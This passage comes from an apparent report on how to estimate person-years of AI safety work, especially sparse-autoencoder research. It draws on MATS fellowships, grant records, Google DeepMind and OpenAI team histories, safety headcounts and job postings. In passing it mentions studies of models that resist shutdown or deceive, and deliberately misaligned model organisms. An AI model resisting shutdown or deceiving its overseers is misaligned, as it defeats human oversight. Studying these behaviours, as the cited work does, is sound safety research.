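| If both stayed for a six-month extension | Add 12 | 16.3 |
| If both stayed for a twelve-month extension | Add 24 instead | 28.3 |

Subtracting a week is an assumption based on one large group of MATS mentors, whose fellows spend about a week trying out projects before they state their preferences. Nanda's fellows may have started sooner, but this matters much less than whether to count the extension, which changes the answer by a factor of four to seven. The poster doesn't settle that question because it was finished before any extension began. Getting a firm figure would require checking what Sun and Jiang published afterwards, or asking them.

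Entries with dates are also easy to divide at a cut-off date. For example, a count of SAE work up to the end of June 2025 would include about two of the ten weeks.

The extension is easier to account for across a whole cohort, because MATS has published the numbers. According to a MATS retrospective, 63 fellows (then called scholars) did research from 8 January to 15 March in the winter 2023–24 cohort, and 36 of them stayed on from April. The main phase comes to 630 person-weeks (12.1 person-years), and a 16-week extension for 36 people adds 576 person-weeks (11.1 person-years). Leaving out the extension would miss nearly half of the cohort's research time.

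A later MATS report on that extension confirms that everyone worked full time and nobody dropped out, although fellows could start late. It gives the end date as 25 July, while the earlier retrospective gives 19 July. For 36 people, the four extra working days add up to about half a person-year, more than the whole main phase of the SAE project took.

### Why a share of presentations is not a share of hours

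At the end of that winter programme, 52% of the presentations featured interpretability research. The organisers thought this was too much and planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance". The figure dates from a few months after *Towards Monosemanticity* made SAEs popular, and it would be a poor guide to any later cohort.

Newer lists give lower shares. MATS put 11 of the 71 posters (15%) under interpretability in summer 2025. MATS (2026) put 17 of 54 (31%) there in winter 2026, when the cohort had 87 fellows. The 2024 figure counts every presentation that featured interpretability, while the later lists place each poster in a single track, so the three percentages don't establish a fall followed by a recovery. The tracks are also loose. In winter 2026, interpretability included work on whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted, which needs no access to the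 model's internal activity. The previous summer, MATS filed a poster on how a model represents itself under evaluations, although the work used the model's internal activity.

A presentation counts once however many people worked on it, even if the categories are perfect. In summer 2025, interpretability had 11 posters (15% of the total) and 16 of the 88 people listed (18%). Governance had eight posters (11%) with one fellow each (9% of the people). For winter 2023–24, MATS later put interpretability at 44% of the fellows' research, eight points below its share of presentations.

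A bigger problem is that a presentation can "feature" a topic that took up little of the team's time. Suppose ten teams of equal size each work for ten weeks, and five of their presentations feature interpretability. If two of those five teams worked only on interpretability and the other three used an interpretability tool for one week each, interpretability took up 23 of the 100 team-weeks, even though half the presentations featured it.

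Counting mentors instead of fellows can also change a research line's apparent share of effort. When MATS classified its winter 2024–25 programme by mentors' research tracks, interpretability had a somewhat larger share of the fellows than of the mentors. Classifying fellows by their mentor's track can also misrepresent their work, because one mentor's fellows may work in different areas. In summer 2025, Joe Benton's fellows had posters under interpretability, evaluations, and oversight and control.

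Project titles identify work on SAEs better than tracks do. If all 98 fellows of summer 2025 worked full time, they worked a total of 980 person-weeks, and Sun and Jiang's 20 weeks are 2% of that. The 2% is a minimum, since other fellows could have used SAEs without naming them. For example, Bartosz Cywiński's project on uncovering a model's secret knowledge tested a range of methods that look inside the model, but his abstract doesn't list them.

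### How much work a year of fellowships represents

One review of hiring in AI safety, from spring 2026, expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to complete research programmes that year. Taking the midpoint and assuming that everyone works full time for 12 weeks gives:

2,250 × 12 / 52 ≈ 520 person-years

That is a surprisingly large amount of work for a field that MATS put at roughly 500 technical researchers in early 2024, and the estimate is almost certainly too high because many programmes are part-time. For example, SPAR (2025) expected more than 200 participants on over 80 projects in its autumn 2025 round. Counting 200 participants as full-time for 14 weeks gives 54 person-years. At SPAR's actual commitment of 5 to 20 hours a week, the total is between 7 and 27 person-years.

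SPAR has since grown, announcing more than 130 projects for its spring 2026 round. At the same 2.5 participants per project, that means about 325 people. Two such rounds a year would make up more than a quarter of the 2,250, if the review counted them. The table shows how the total changes with the share of part-time fellows, assuming they average 12.5 hours a week.

| Share of fellows who are part-time | Person-years |
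|---|---|
| None | 519 |
| A quarter | 430 |
| Half | 341 |

Twelve weeks is also only a rough average. The autumn 2026 MATS programme lasted ten weeks (MATS, 2026). The ERA fellowship in Cambridge also lasts ten weeks, while the Astra Fellowship in Berkeley lasts five months. Extensions raise the total again. If half of the fellows were part-time and 300 of the others stayed for another six months, the total would rise from 341 to 491 person-years, close to the original 520. That agreement would be a coincidence and shouldn't make the 520 more credible.

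People who complete two fellowships affect the headcount more than the working time. In an analysis of 647 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, 21.5% of alumni had done at least one other fellowship, and 11% had gone on to another afterwards. If all of those later fellowships fell in the same year as the first, 2,250 completions would represent about 2,000 people. The person-years would stay the same unless the programmes overlapped, because two separate 12-week periods are still 24 weeks of work. Overlap is possible when one programme is part-time, and then the Frascati limit of one FTE per person applies.

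Very little of this total of 2,250 can be traced to named projects with known hours. MATS has the most detailed records of the five programmes compared here, but its first two cohorts of 2026 had room for 207 fellows combined, about 9% of the total.

### The same fellow in several records

Some of the double counting happens within a single list. The summer 2025 page repeats several projects as a talk, a poster and a remote session, so counting rows would overstate the number of projects. Bruce Lee is on two posters, one about whether models can control their written reasoning and one about training agents to report their own misbehaviour. Crediting him with ten weeks on each would count 20 weeks instead of ten. Names also vary. The same project has Eyon Jang on its talk and Yeonwoo Jang on its poster, with the same two colleagues, so a program that matches names exactly would count an extra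 person.

MATS also has a page for each paper its fellows helped write, and it marks the fellows in the author list. Only Joshua Engels is marked on the paper in which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues test SAE probes. Three of the eight authors are marked on the paper in which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues argue that SAEs don't find a complete set of basic features. Adam Karvonen is marked on three other SAE papers. One is by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues on measuring SAE quality, and another is by Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues on SAEs of several sizes nested inside each other. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, by Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, tests SAEs on models that play board games.

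The five papers contain 11 such marks but only seven different people. Allowing ten weeks per mark gives 25 person-months, or 16 if each person is counted once. The lower figure is safer, but it could be too low if fellows stayed for an extension, or too high if they worked on other things during the main phase.

A researcher can't be assigned to one method, because their work may change between projects. Karvonen was back on the MATS list in summer 2025 under a different mentor, with a project on training models to report on their own internal states. Counting all of his MATS time as SAE work would wrongly include that summer.

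Some people named on paper pages also appear in grant records. Logan Smith and Samuel Marks, who co-wrote the board-game paper, have already appeared as the recipients of an LTFF stipend and an Open Philanthropy grant. An archived MATS page lists Joseph Bloom as a fellow in the winter 2023–24 cohort, and his six-month Manifund grant dates from July 2023, so the two periods may overlap by a few weeks. He also co-wrote Leask and colleagues' paper, which does not mark him as a fellow, and was the LASR Labs mentor for *A is for Absorption*. Fellows also move between programmes. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* includes Jazon Szabo, who had already been through both LASR Labs and MATS. A good starting point for combining the lists is one row per person, with the dates of each programme.

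### Work that never reaches a list

MATS's *Summer 2025* confirms that the summer 2025 cohort had 98 fellows, and MATS says that all of them contributed to the poster session. The published list has only 88 names, so ten fellows are missing. At ten weeks each, they account for almost two person-years of work with no listed topic.

A larger gap comes before the programme starts. According to *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*, Nanda planned to take about 32 candidates into a five-week online trial for the winter 2026 cohort and keep about eight for the 12-week research phase. If they worked full time, the 24 who left would have put in 120 person-weeks, more than the 96 that the eight would spend in the research phase. But most of the trial may be training. In the winter 2023–24 version, the first three weeks consisted of lectures, discussions and reading groups on topics including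 SAEs, and only the last two were a research sprint. Counting just the sprint reduces the 120 person-weeks to 48, or 11 person-months, which is still more than twice as long as Sun and Jiang's main phase.

Failed projects are easier to find in fellowship lists than in author lists, because fellows present whatever they have at the end. But about a quarter of the fellows in the 2024 extension published nothing, not even a blog post or a code repository. If that share holds for all 36 fellows, nine people worked full time for four months, or about three person-years in total, and left no public result. Some of their projects may have failed, while others may have run out of time or continued elsewhere.

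No list records mentors' hours either. In winter 2023–24, fellows estimated how long their mentor spent communicating with them each week. The median was 2.0 hours and the average 3.0. Multiplying the average by 63 fellows and ten weeks gives 1,890 hours, or 0.9 person-years, which is about 7% of the fellows' own time in the main phase. This total counts a meeting more than once if several fellows attended and each reported the full hour, and it leaves out the time mentors spent reading drafts, planning projects and selecting applicants.

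Mentoring is a larger share of the work in part-time programmes. SPAR asks its mentors for 2 to 10 hours a week. With 2.5 participants per project at 5 to 20 hours each, a single mentor adds 16% to 20% to the participants' total hours.

These mentoring hours should be left out if the count already includes the mentor's main job. For example, a mentor who works full time at Google DeepMind already counts as one FTE there. The mentoring may also have replaced other work on the same research line, since 74% of the mentors surveyed that winter said they would otherwise have spent the time on projects they were already pursuing.

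### What fellows do afterwards

A ten-week programme gives 2.3 person-months of work per fellow. A fellow who continues with the same method for another year adds 12 more, so the total effort on a method depends heavily on how many fellows continue.

The most detailed evidence is a 2024 MATS survey of alumni of its first four programmes, which ran until summer 2023. Seventy-two people responded, 46% of those eligible. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control (keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, or safe to use even if they aren't), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%.

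More than half of the alumni didn't answer, and they may well differ from those who did. Someone with a job in the field has good news to report and is probably still in touch with the organisers, while someone who has left may ignore the email. The 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, so there were about 157 alumni in total, and 78% of the respondents is 56 people. The true share working on alignment could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of the other 85 were, to 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but if people who had left the field were less likely to respond, the true share was below 78%.

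Small numbers are also a problem. MATS reported that one of 72 respondents (1.4%) worked on AI capabilities. It had first reported 7%, but then excluded two people who fell outside the survey's scope and two who had answered late. Including the late answers would raise the figure to three of 74, or 4.1%.

Later figures for all alumni are similar. In its call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS reported that about 80% of alumni were in AI safety or security, and its home page now gives 75% for those who took part before 2026. These figures are almost useless for attributing effort to a research line, because "AI safety" covers every line, though they may be good measures of whether the programme keeps people in the field. Multiplying the number of SAE fellows by 78% and by the years since their programme would assume that none of them changed topic, but Karvonen changed topic while he still appeared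 on MATS's lists.

The survey's written answers better show how varied these careers are. One respondent was turning an idea from the fellowship into a PhD project, which could mean several more years on the same research line. Another had a postdoctoral job on unrelated topics and thought about alignment in their spare time. A third was about to pause a PhD and join Anthropic to work on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehavior. Anyone tracing that person's time after the move would have to rely on what Anthropic publishes about its teams.

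## Team announcements and staff lists of AI companies

The public record of a researcher's working time usually stops when they take a job at an AI company. The company pays them from its own budget, so there is no grant entry with a length in months, and the job has no fixed end as a fellowship does. Companies don't publish time records, and they often rearrange their teams. But any count of work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) has to include company staff, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind both had teams working on the method. Outsiders have to rely on team pages, research posts, author lists, news of departures and occasional statements of team size.

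The most direct attempt to get numbers was a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies on safety. It asked each company to list its technical safety teams, describe their work and estimate the full-time equivalents on each, counting everyone once under their main team. Of the five companies that returned the survey, only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+" for a team working on the immediate safety of its products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without numbers, and the index shows no answer from Google DeepMind to this question.

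Companies surely know roughly how many people are on their teams, so the numbers are probably missing because companies have not disclosed them. But even complete answers would have given only team totals, which are too broad to isolate work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

### Google DeepMind's decision on sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it was cutting back its research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Companies rarely announce such cutbacks. The post by Smith and colleagues describes the experiments behind the decision. The team reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with hard problems, such as catching a deceptive model, they should already do something useful that simpler methods couldn't. It tested them on detecting harmful requests because other people cared about the task and the results were easy to measure.

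The researchers trained probes on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's openly available models, and then tested them on 3,850 prompts of an unfamiliar kind. These included jailbreaks absent from the training data and harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as an instruction to find synonyms for the words in a harmful prompt. The team expected SAE probes to handle this change better, because a probe that can use only a few features is less able to learn accidental patterns.

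The opposite happened. Ordinary probes scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 features could, and it did worse than ordinary probes only on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

Another experiment suggested part of the reason. The team trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This made almost no difference on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones it lowered the probes' performance by 0.048 points, or 0.039 with the SAEs trained on chat data. The SAEs were evidently discarding information that the task needed.

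This was one task on one model, and Smith and colleagues didn't consider it enough by itself to justify a change of direction. They also relied on negative results from other groups, including Kantamneni and colleagues. The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, which had helped clean the data for both kinds of probe. One feature that responded to question marks led the team to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. Without that correction, the ordinary probes might have learned to detect question marks.

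The team stopped prioritizing research on understanding and improving SAEs, "at least for the short term". It planned to work instead on comparing models, studying models trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason in writing before they answer. It kept using SAEs to explore puzzling behaviour and was open to returning to the research if someone made progress on the method's main problems.

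The date is the most valuable part of the post for counting research effort. Assuming that all eight authors worked full time on improving SAEs until the end of 2025 would add 72 person-months for April through December, most or all of which the team had said it would spend on other things. Later work fits the announcement. Arb Research's list of Google DeepMind's 2025 output includes work by Rajamanoharan and Nanda on why models resist being shut down, and by Smith, Nanda and Bilal Chughtai on how to test deception detectors.

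Still, not everyone involved stopped working on SAEs in March. Nanda mentored Sun and Jiang's SAE project at MATS that summer, after his team had cut back. A count that includes people who use SAEs as a tool would also have to continue past March, but there is no record of how often the team used them.

The post has no matching start date. Smith and colleagues write that they had "invested a lot of our energy" in SAEs, but they don't say how large the team was or how many months it spent. They had already released Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs trained on Gemma models, so the work began well before the experiments in the post. To find out how long the whole effort took, a reader has to work back through the team's earlier publications.

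### What contribution statements record

Many large machine-learning papers include a contribution statement that matches authors to tasks such as building the software, running the experiments or writing the text. Some statements mark only the main contributors. For example, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* lists five core contributors. Readers can use these marks to decide whose time to look into first.

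The Google DeepMind post is more specific, because each of its five parts has its own list of names.

| Part of the post | People named |
|---|---|
| Training SAEs on chat data | Smith, Conmy, McDougall |
| Probing for harmful requests | Smith, Rajamanoharan, Conmy |
| Finding faults in the datasets | Rajamanoharan, Smith, Conmy |
| Scoring features that are active very often | McDougall |
| Training SAEs with fewer such features | Rajamanoharan, McDougall, Smith |

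Four people share all 13 credits. The other four authors, Janos Kramar, Tom Lieberum, Rohin Shah and Neel Nanda, have none. They may have supervised the work, commented on drafts or built tools that the others used. Counting all eight as equal contributors would probably overstate the effort on these experiments, while counting only the four with credits would leave out any work the others did.

The number of credits each person has, four for Smith and three for each of the others, is a poor guide to how they divided their time, because the parts required very different amounts of work. The part on scoring the features is a short argument about how to calculate an average, whereas the last part required training several kinds of large SAE from scratch. An asterisk marks Smith and Rajamanoharan as equal contributors, but two people can share credit equally after working different hours.

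Contribution statements don't list hours because their purpose is to assign credit and responsibility. Researchers on several projects may not know how they divided their time, and a company may not want competitors to know how many people it has working on a problem. The statements are most useful for narrowing down a list of names. The time spent has to be estimated from other sources, such as a series of dated posts by the same people on the same method.

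### The Superalignment team at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team to work out how people could control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, were to lead it. OpenAI aimed to solve the problem within four years and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. It did not announce how many people would work on the team.

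Less than a year later, both leaders had resigned and the team no longer existed. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to its share, according to six people familiar with its work. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips. One of the six said that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

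The promise would have been a poor measure of labour even if OpenAI had kept it, because a team of ten and a team of a hundred can use the same number of chips. The more useful figure is in Kahn's account of the end, when the company told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was moving them elsewhere. If the team had 25 full-time members from 5 July 2023 to 17 May 2024, about 10.4 months, it put in:

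25 × 10.4 / 12 ≈ 22 person-years

An estimate based on the announcement, crediting the same team with four years of work, would be 100 person-years, more than four times as much.

The estimate of 22 person-years is uncertain. The team size of 25 dates from after the resignations, and the team may have been larger or smaller before. The team's end date is also unclear, because OpenAI told reporters that it had begun merging the work into other teams "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If everyone had moved a month before the news, the total would be about two person-years lower.

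The start has a similar problem, because OpenAI drew the first members from its existing alignment team and other parts of the company. Some of them were presumably already doing similar research, so part of the work may have begun before July 2023 under another name. The announcement also doesn't show how the team divided its time. The team's plans included using AI to help people judge the work of other AI, automating interpretability, and deliberately training misaligned models to see whether tests would catch them. Splitting the 22 person-years equally among these lines would be a guess.

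Some of the research may well have continued after the team closed, since most of its remaining members stayed at OpenAI at first. News of departures helps track individuals. The business magazine Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left OpenAI by late August, including the co-founder John Schulman. Such reports give a name and an approximate end date, but seldom the method the person was working on. People who leave may also join another company. Arb Research lists Leike at Anthropic as head of a team called Scalable Alignment. An annual count could include him twice if it took names from both companies, or miss him altogether if it removed everyone who left OpenAI.

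### New names for old teams

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work again since then. At the end of 2025, Arb Research found "no named successor to Superalignment" and listed interpretability as one of several groups within the larger Safety Systems division. In its answer to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, OpenAI described several safety research teams under Johannes Heidecke, who leads Safety Systems, and Mia Glaese, who leads Alignment. The answer now had separate entries for mechanistic interpretability and for interpreting a model's written reasoning.

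OpenAI introduced its list as "subteams and projects", so an entry could be a permanent team of ten or a temporary project for two. The two interpretability entries therefore don't show that the work had doubled. Arb Research described most of Meta's safety work as "integrated into" research on making models more capable, although it also listed an alignment group. In 2026 Meta named a combined team for preparedness, red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment, along with a team for AI security. The change could mean new staff or a new label for existing staff.

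Staff changes at OpenAI can also move a person from the company's records to a funder's. Arb Research listed Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, under safety at OpenAI in 2025. According to OpenAI's survey answer, he has since become Head of AI Resilience at the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent. On 24 March 2026 the foundation committed to investing at least $1 billion within 12 months, with resilience to AI risks as a core area. Zaremba's time should now be counted as a funder's work, and the research he funds should be attributed to the recipients.

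It is safer to track people than team names, because a list of team names can lead readers to assume that the same people did the same work throughout. A table with one row per person shows a visible gap for any year without evidence.

### Safety staff as a share of each company

Arb Research lists 13 safety-related teams at Anthropic and seven at Google DeepMind. Most of the Anthropic entries name a leader, though two have question marks where the reviewers were unsure. Both companies have an interpretability team, which is the most likely place to find work on SAEs, but neither team's entry includes a headcount.

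The review also names individuals, under the heading "Some names". It lists 29 people for Google DeepMind, including six of the SAE post's eight authors. The two missing are Tom Lieberum and Callum McDougall, who worked on three of the post's five parts. Counting the names would therefore miss staff who worked on SAEs. It could also include people who aren't full-time staff, since the list for Elon Musk's xAI begins with an adviser, Dan Hendrycks.

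A table by Arb Research gives upper limits on the safety team's share of all employees at five companies. Text copies of the table can lose the row with the company names, but the other rows identify them. The 2% column is Meta's, because it has no entry for the European Union's code of practice on AI, which Meta refused to sign. The 1% column is xAI's, because it lists only the code's safety chapter, the one part xAI accepted. The 5% column is Anthropic's, because it puts the leadership's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%, a figure that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given. The remaining two columns are for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and both limits are 3%, so it doesn't matter here which is which.

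In a March Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) offered a "rough estimate" that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, reports about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. These figures are second-hand, and the summary notes that Olson did not define a safety role.

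| Company | Upper limit, Arb Research, 2025 | Headcount reported by Mentat, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Under 5% | Not given separately |
| Google DeepMind | Under 3% | Not given separately |
| OpenAI | Under 3% | About 200 people |
| Meta | Under 2% | Not included |
| xAI | Under 1% | Two or three people |
| Four companies without Meta | Not given | About 373 people, or 3.4% |

The averages look similar, but the details are hard to reconcile. If OpenAI's 200 people were less than 3% of its staff, it must have had more than 6,600 employees. That would leave about 4,400 of the 11,000 for the other three companies. Yet Anthropic alone had around 3,000 employees in May 2026, according to an organisation chart by Palazzolo, a reporter at the technology news site The Information. Google DeepMind and xAI would then have had only about 1,400 people between them, which is implausibly few.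 The two sources probably counted different jobs as safety work, and OpenAI may also have hired more safety staff between the two dates.

Converting a percentage into a number of staff also requires a headcount from the month the percentage describes. Palazzolo's chart shows Anthropic growing from roughly 300 employees in December 2023 to 3,000 in May 2026. At a constant growth rate, it would have had about 2,000 at the end of 2025, when Arb Research set its 5% limit. The limit would then be 100 safety staff, but 150 if applied to the May headcount. Shares are also a misleading measure of effort when a company grows this fast, because one that halves its safety share while growing tenfold has five times as many safety staff.

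None of this shows how much effort went into a particular research line. Even if Anthropic had exactly 100 safety staff, they would be spread over 13 teams, and only some members of one or two teams would have worked on SAEs. In one count of the whole field, a figure for Google DeepMind is disputed because of a similar lack of definitions.

### Staff who do some safety work

Counts of safety staff usually include only people whose main job is safety, so they would leave out an engineer on another team who occasionally trains SAEs or maintains the software for them. The Future of Life Institute's survey would have left out this work too, because it asked companies to count each person under one primary team.

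The biggest uncertainty of this kind is whether to count the teams that train a finished language model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous ones. Arb Research treats this as a research line called iterative alignment and estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents work on it "in some sense", mostly at the large companies. That is more than the 373 people in Olson's reported count. These teams belong in a total only if making a product behave well counts as safety research. The choice matters less for estimating effort on SAEs, since most people on these teams have no reason to use them.

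Even a precise staff list would not show what each researcher works on. Arb Research quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that he very rarely gets to have anybody work on anything, because researchers choose for themselves. He may have been exaggerating, but a researcher's recent papers are usually better evidence of their research topic than the name of their team.

### Work that companies publish late or not at all

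Papers have their own bias, because companies decide which results to release. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke tried to measure safety's share of the research companies publish. He collected 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind, and had a language model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. The share fell steadily at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind.

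The fall at Anthropic is weak evidence that the company was doing less safety research. A reader pointed out that many of its safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which the count had missed. Finke also suggested that Anthropic's product teams might have become more vocal. He counts every publication equally, so a brief post has the same weight as a paper that took a year. He proposed weighting publications by their number of authors in a later version, which would help a little but would still count each author's contribution equally.

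Other readers objected that publications can exaggerate the share of a company's staff who work on safety. Companies seldom publish research that makes their best models more capable, since competitors could copy it, but they are more willing to publish safety work. For example, a hypothetical company might have five safety researchers and 95 others, each producing one result a year. If it published 60% of the safety results and 3% of the rest, safety would make up about half of its publications (3 of 5.85), even though only 5% of its researchers worked on safety.

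A count of publications will also miss safety work, or assign it to the wrong year, if a company blocks or delays the papers. Finke reports that safety researchers he knew at Google DeepMind seemed to have more difficulty getting permission to publish. He guessed that outsiders would see successful results within about six months, but a reader replied that companies rarely share their capability advances at all.

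New places to publish can also create false trends. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it started an alignment blog in December 2025 to share research in progress sooner. A rise in posts during 2026 could come from the same number of people publishing smaller pieces of work. Job advertisements don't show current staffing either, since they describe work that a company wants someone to do.

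Informal posts have an advantage over papers because they can include abandoned work. Smith and colleagues described their post as a set of findings that they didn't think would make a good paper. One was a new way of training SAEs so that fewer features are active on a large share of text. When a reader questioned the method, a member of the team replied that they would probably have checked it more thoroughly if they had been continuing with SAEs. They published it anyway in case others found it useful, so at least some of their effort on it is on record.

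## Job postings

A job posting shows that an employer intends to hire, not who already works there. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) counts 331,445 US postings in 2025 for jobs that involve building AI systems, and estimates that about 519,000 people in the US held such jobs in March 2026. If every posting had led to one hire, employers would have recruited the equivalent of nearly two thirds of that workforce in a year.

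Job postings provide evidence of hiring but not of departures, so they can't measure a team's net growth on their own. Some vacancies replace people who left, and employers seldom mention this in the posting.

### From posting to work done

A job posting leads to working time only if the vacancy is real, the employer fills it, and the new hire starts and works on the advertised subject. Google DeepMind's recruitment in February 2025 shows how much information is lost between the posting and the work.

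Google DeepMind's advertisement for a *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety / AGI Safety & Alignment* covered two teams and 15 areas of work, from the safety of image generators to interpretability. It did not list the number of vacancies, so counting it as one interpretability job, or as one job per area, would be a guess.

It is also unclear from a posting whether anyone was hired. Shah (2025), in *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, wrote that the AGI safety team would focus on hiring engineers first and keep the applications for more hiring later in the year. One posting could therefore lead to hires many months apart. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, also warns of "ghost jobs" that employers don't mean to fill.

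New hires can start long after a job is posted. Shah encouraged people to apply even if they weren't free until the second half of 2025. For a later round, Farquhar and Shah (2026) estimated in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that the selection process would take a couple of months or more. Someone who applied at the end of February 2025, received an offer two months later and gave three months' notice would have started at the end of July. They would have contributed five person-months of work in 2025, whereas counting from the application date would give ten.

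Even then, the new hire may work on something else. Shah wrote that the team generally doesn't assign people to topics, and that researchers can choose their own projects if they persuade him the work is valuable and find enough collaborators. The advertisement did ask for expertise in the area people applied to, so a complete change of subject in the first few months seems unlikely.

### Where to find postings

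Company careers pages have the original text, but companies edit postings and take them down. Web archives keep dated copies of some of these pages, and other job sites copy the text. An archived copy shows that the posting was online on the date of the copy. Dates on job sites are less reliable. For example, one site marked the Google DeepMind advertisement as removed on 19 February 2025, although the text gave a deadline of 7 March.

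The best-known collection of AI safety job postings is the job board of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Its staff regularly check the vacancy pages of a list of organisations and choose the roles they find promising. According to 80,000 Hours, they normally spend less than a minute on a familiar type of role, and the board may under-represent large organisations, which have too many vacancies to review. Anyone can view the listings as a spreadsheet.

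*Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) gives an average of 63 AI roles a month on the 80,000 Hours job board in 2023 and 105 in 2024. This growth is hard to interpret because staff also became better at finding jobs. They noticed fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind. Better searching probably affects this comparison between companies less than it affects the overall total.

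### Reading one posting closely

Few company job postings are more relevant to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) than Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability* (copy from January 2026). The table marks the phrases that could help classify it.

| Phrase in the posting | What it identifies | How precisely |
|---|---|---|
| "The Interpretability team at Anthropic" | Team | Exactly |
| "Interpretability Architectures project" | A joint project with the team that trains new models | Exactly, but not everyone hired would join it |
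| "mechanistic interpretability" | Method | Broadly, since the field includes much besides SAEs |
| "Create and analyze new interpretability features and circuits" | Method | Fairly well, since Anthropic has mostly found features with SAEs and their relatives |
| "strong track record of scientific research (in any field)" | Seniority | Rules out beginners, but sets no level |
| $315,000 to $560,000 a year | Seniority | Poorly, because the range could cover several levels |

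The term "sparse autoencoder" (SAE) doesn't appear in the text, so a reader has to know that the "millions of features" Anthropic mentions came from SAEs. An older Anthropic advertisement for managers of the same team, *Research Manager, Interpretability*, more explicitly describes the team as "actively scaling dictionary learning to larger models". Dictionary learning is the general technique behind SAEs, so a keyword search should include both names.

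### What a safety job board contains

The most detailed analysis of the 80,000 Hours board is Żurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI safety* (2026). It covers AI safety and security postings from 540 organisations, which the board listed between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026. Żurek counted the skill tags that 80,000 Hours had attached to each posting.

Of the 645 postings from six AI companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek), 314 (48.7%) were tagged for information security and 239 (37.1%) for research, with 52 tagged for both. Security staff protect a company's models and systems from attackers, which may well make AI safer but doesn't add working time to a research line such as SAEs. Counting all 645 postings as safety research would give 2.7 times as many as counting only those tagged for research.

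The research tag is still a poor filter. Across the whole board, 414 of the 1,571 research postings also had a policy tag, so many of them were probably for people who study laws and institutions. The tag could also exclude relevant jobs, such as building the software for training SAEs, because 142 postings at the AI companies called for software engineering but not research. 80,000 Hours also lists some jobs mainly because they help people build skills for later, so a research job on the board may not be in safety research.

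### How CSET counts AI workers

Rathinam and Kinoshita's report for CSET classifies job postings more carefully, to separate people who build AI systems from people who merely use them. It includes a posting if the role clearly contributes to building AI. If the contribution is uncertain, it includes the posting only when the job clearly requires technical AI skills.

Experts applied this rule to 1,023 postings by hand and found 230 AI development jobs. The team then wrote more than 60 simpler, automated tests. For example, the phrase "build machine learning pipelines" counted in a posting's favour, and the job title "attorney" counted against it. Some tests queried a language model. The team used software to combine the results into provisional labels for 50,000 postings, then trained a classifier on those labels.

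They checked the classifier on 108 other postings they had labelled by hand. Its scores imply that it found 43 of the 45 AI development jobs and wrongly included seven of the other 63. AI development jobs made up 42% of this test but less than 1% of the job market, so the error rates may differ in the full data.

False positives do more damage when a category is rare. Suppose 20 of the 3,654 postings in Żurek's sample were for SAE work, and a classifier found all 20 but also wrongly picked 1% of the rest. It would return 56 postings, 36 of them wrong. A sample this small doesn't need a classifier, since it is less than four times as large as the set that CSET's experts labelled by hand.

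A harder problem is that a posting may be too vague for any rule to classify. Applied to SAEs, CSET's rule would probably exclude the Anthropic posting, because the text doesn't make clear whether the role would contribute to SAE work or require knowledge of SAEs. A count could then miss hires at one of the companies that did most to develop the method.

To get from postings to people, Rathinam and Kinoshita made a separate calculation for each occupation and added up the results:

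AI development workers = share of the occupation's postings that are for AI development × people employed in the occupation

For example, 52% of data scientist postings since 2010 were for AI development. At that share, a hypothetical 100,000 data scientists would include 52,000 AI development workers. The total of 519,000 is far below the nearly 28 million that CSET's previous method gives, because that method counts everyone in the chosen occupations.

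The calculation assumes that AI development makes up the same share of existing jobs as of advertised jobs. Rathinam and Kinoshita cite earlier studies in support but acknowledge that nobody has tested it directly for AI roles. The assumption is risky for a research line that is growing or shrinking. If ten researchers all work on SAEs and their team advertises two jobs for people to work on probes, the formula gives an SAE workforce of zero.

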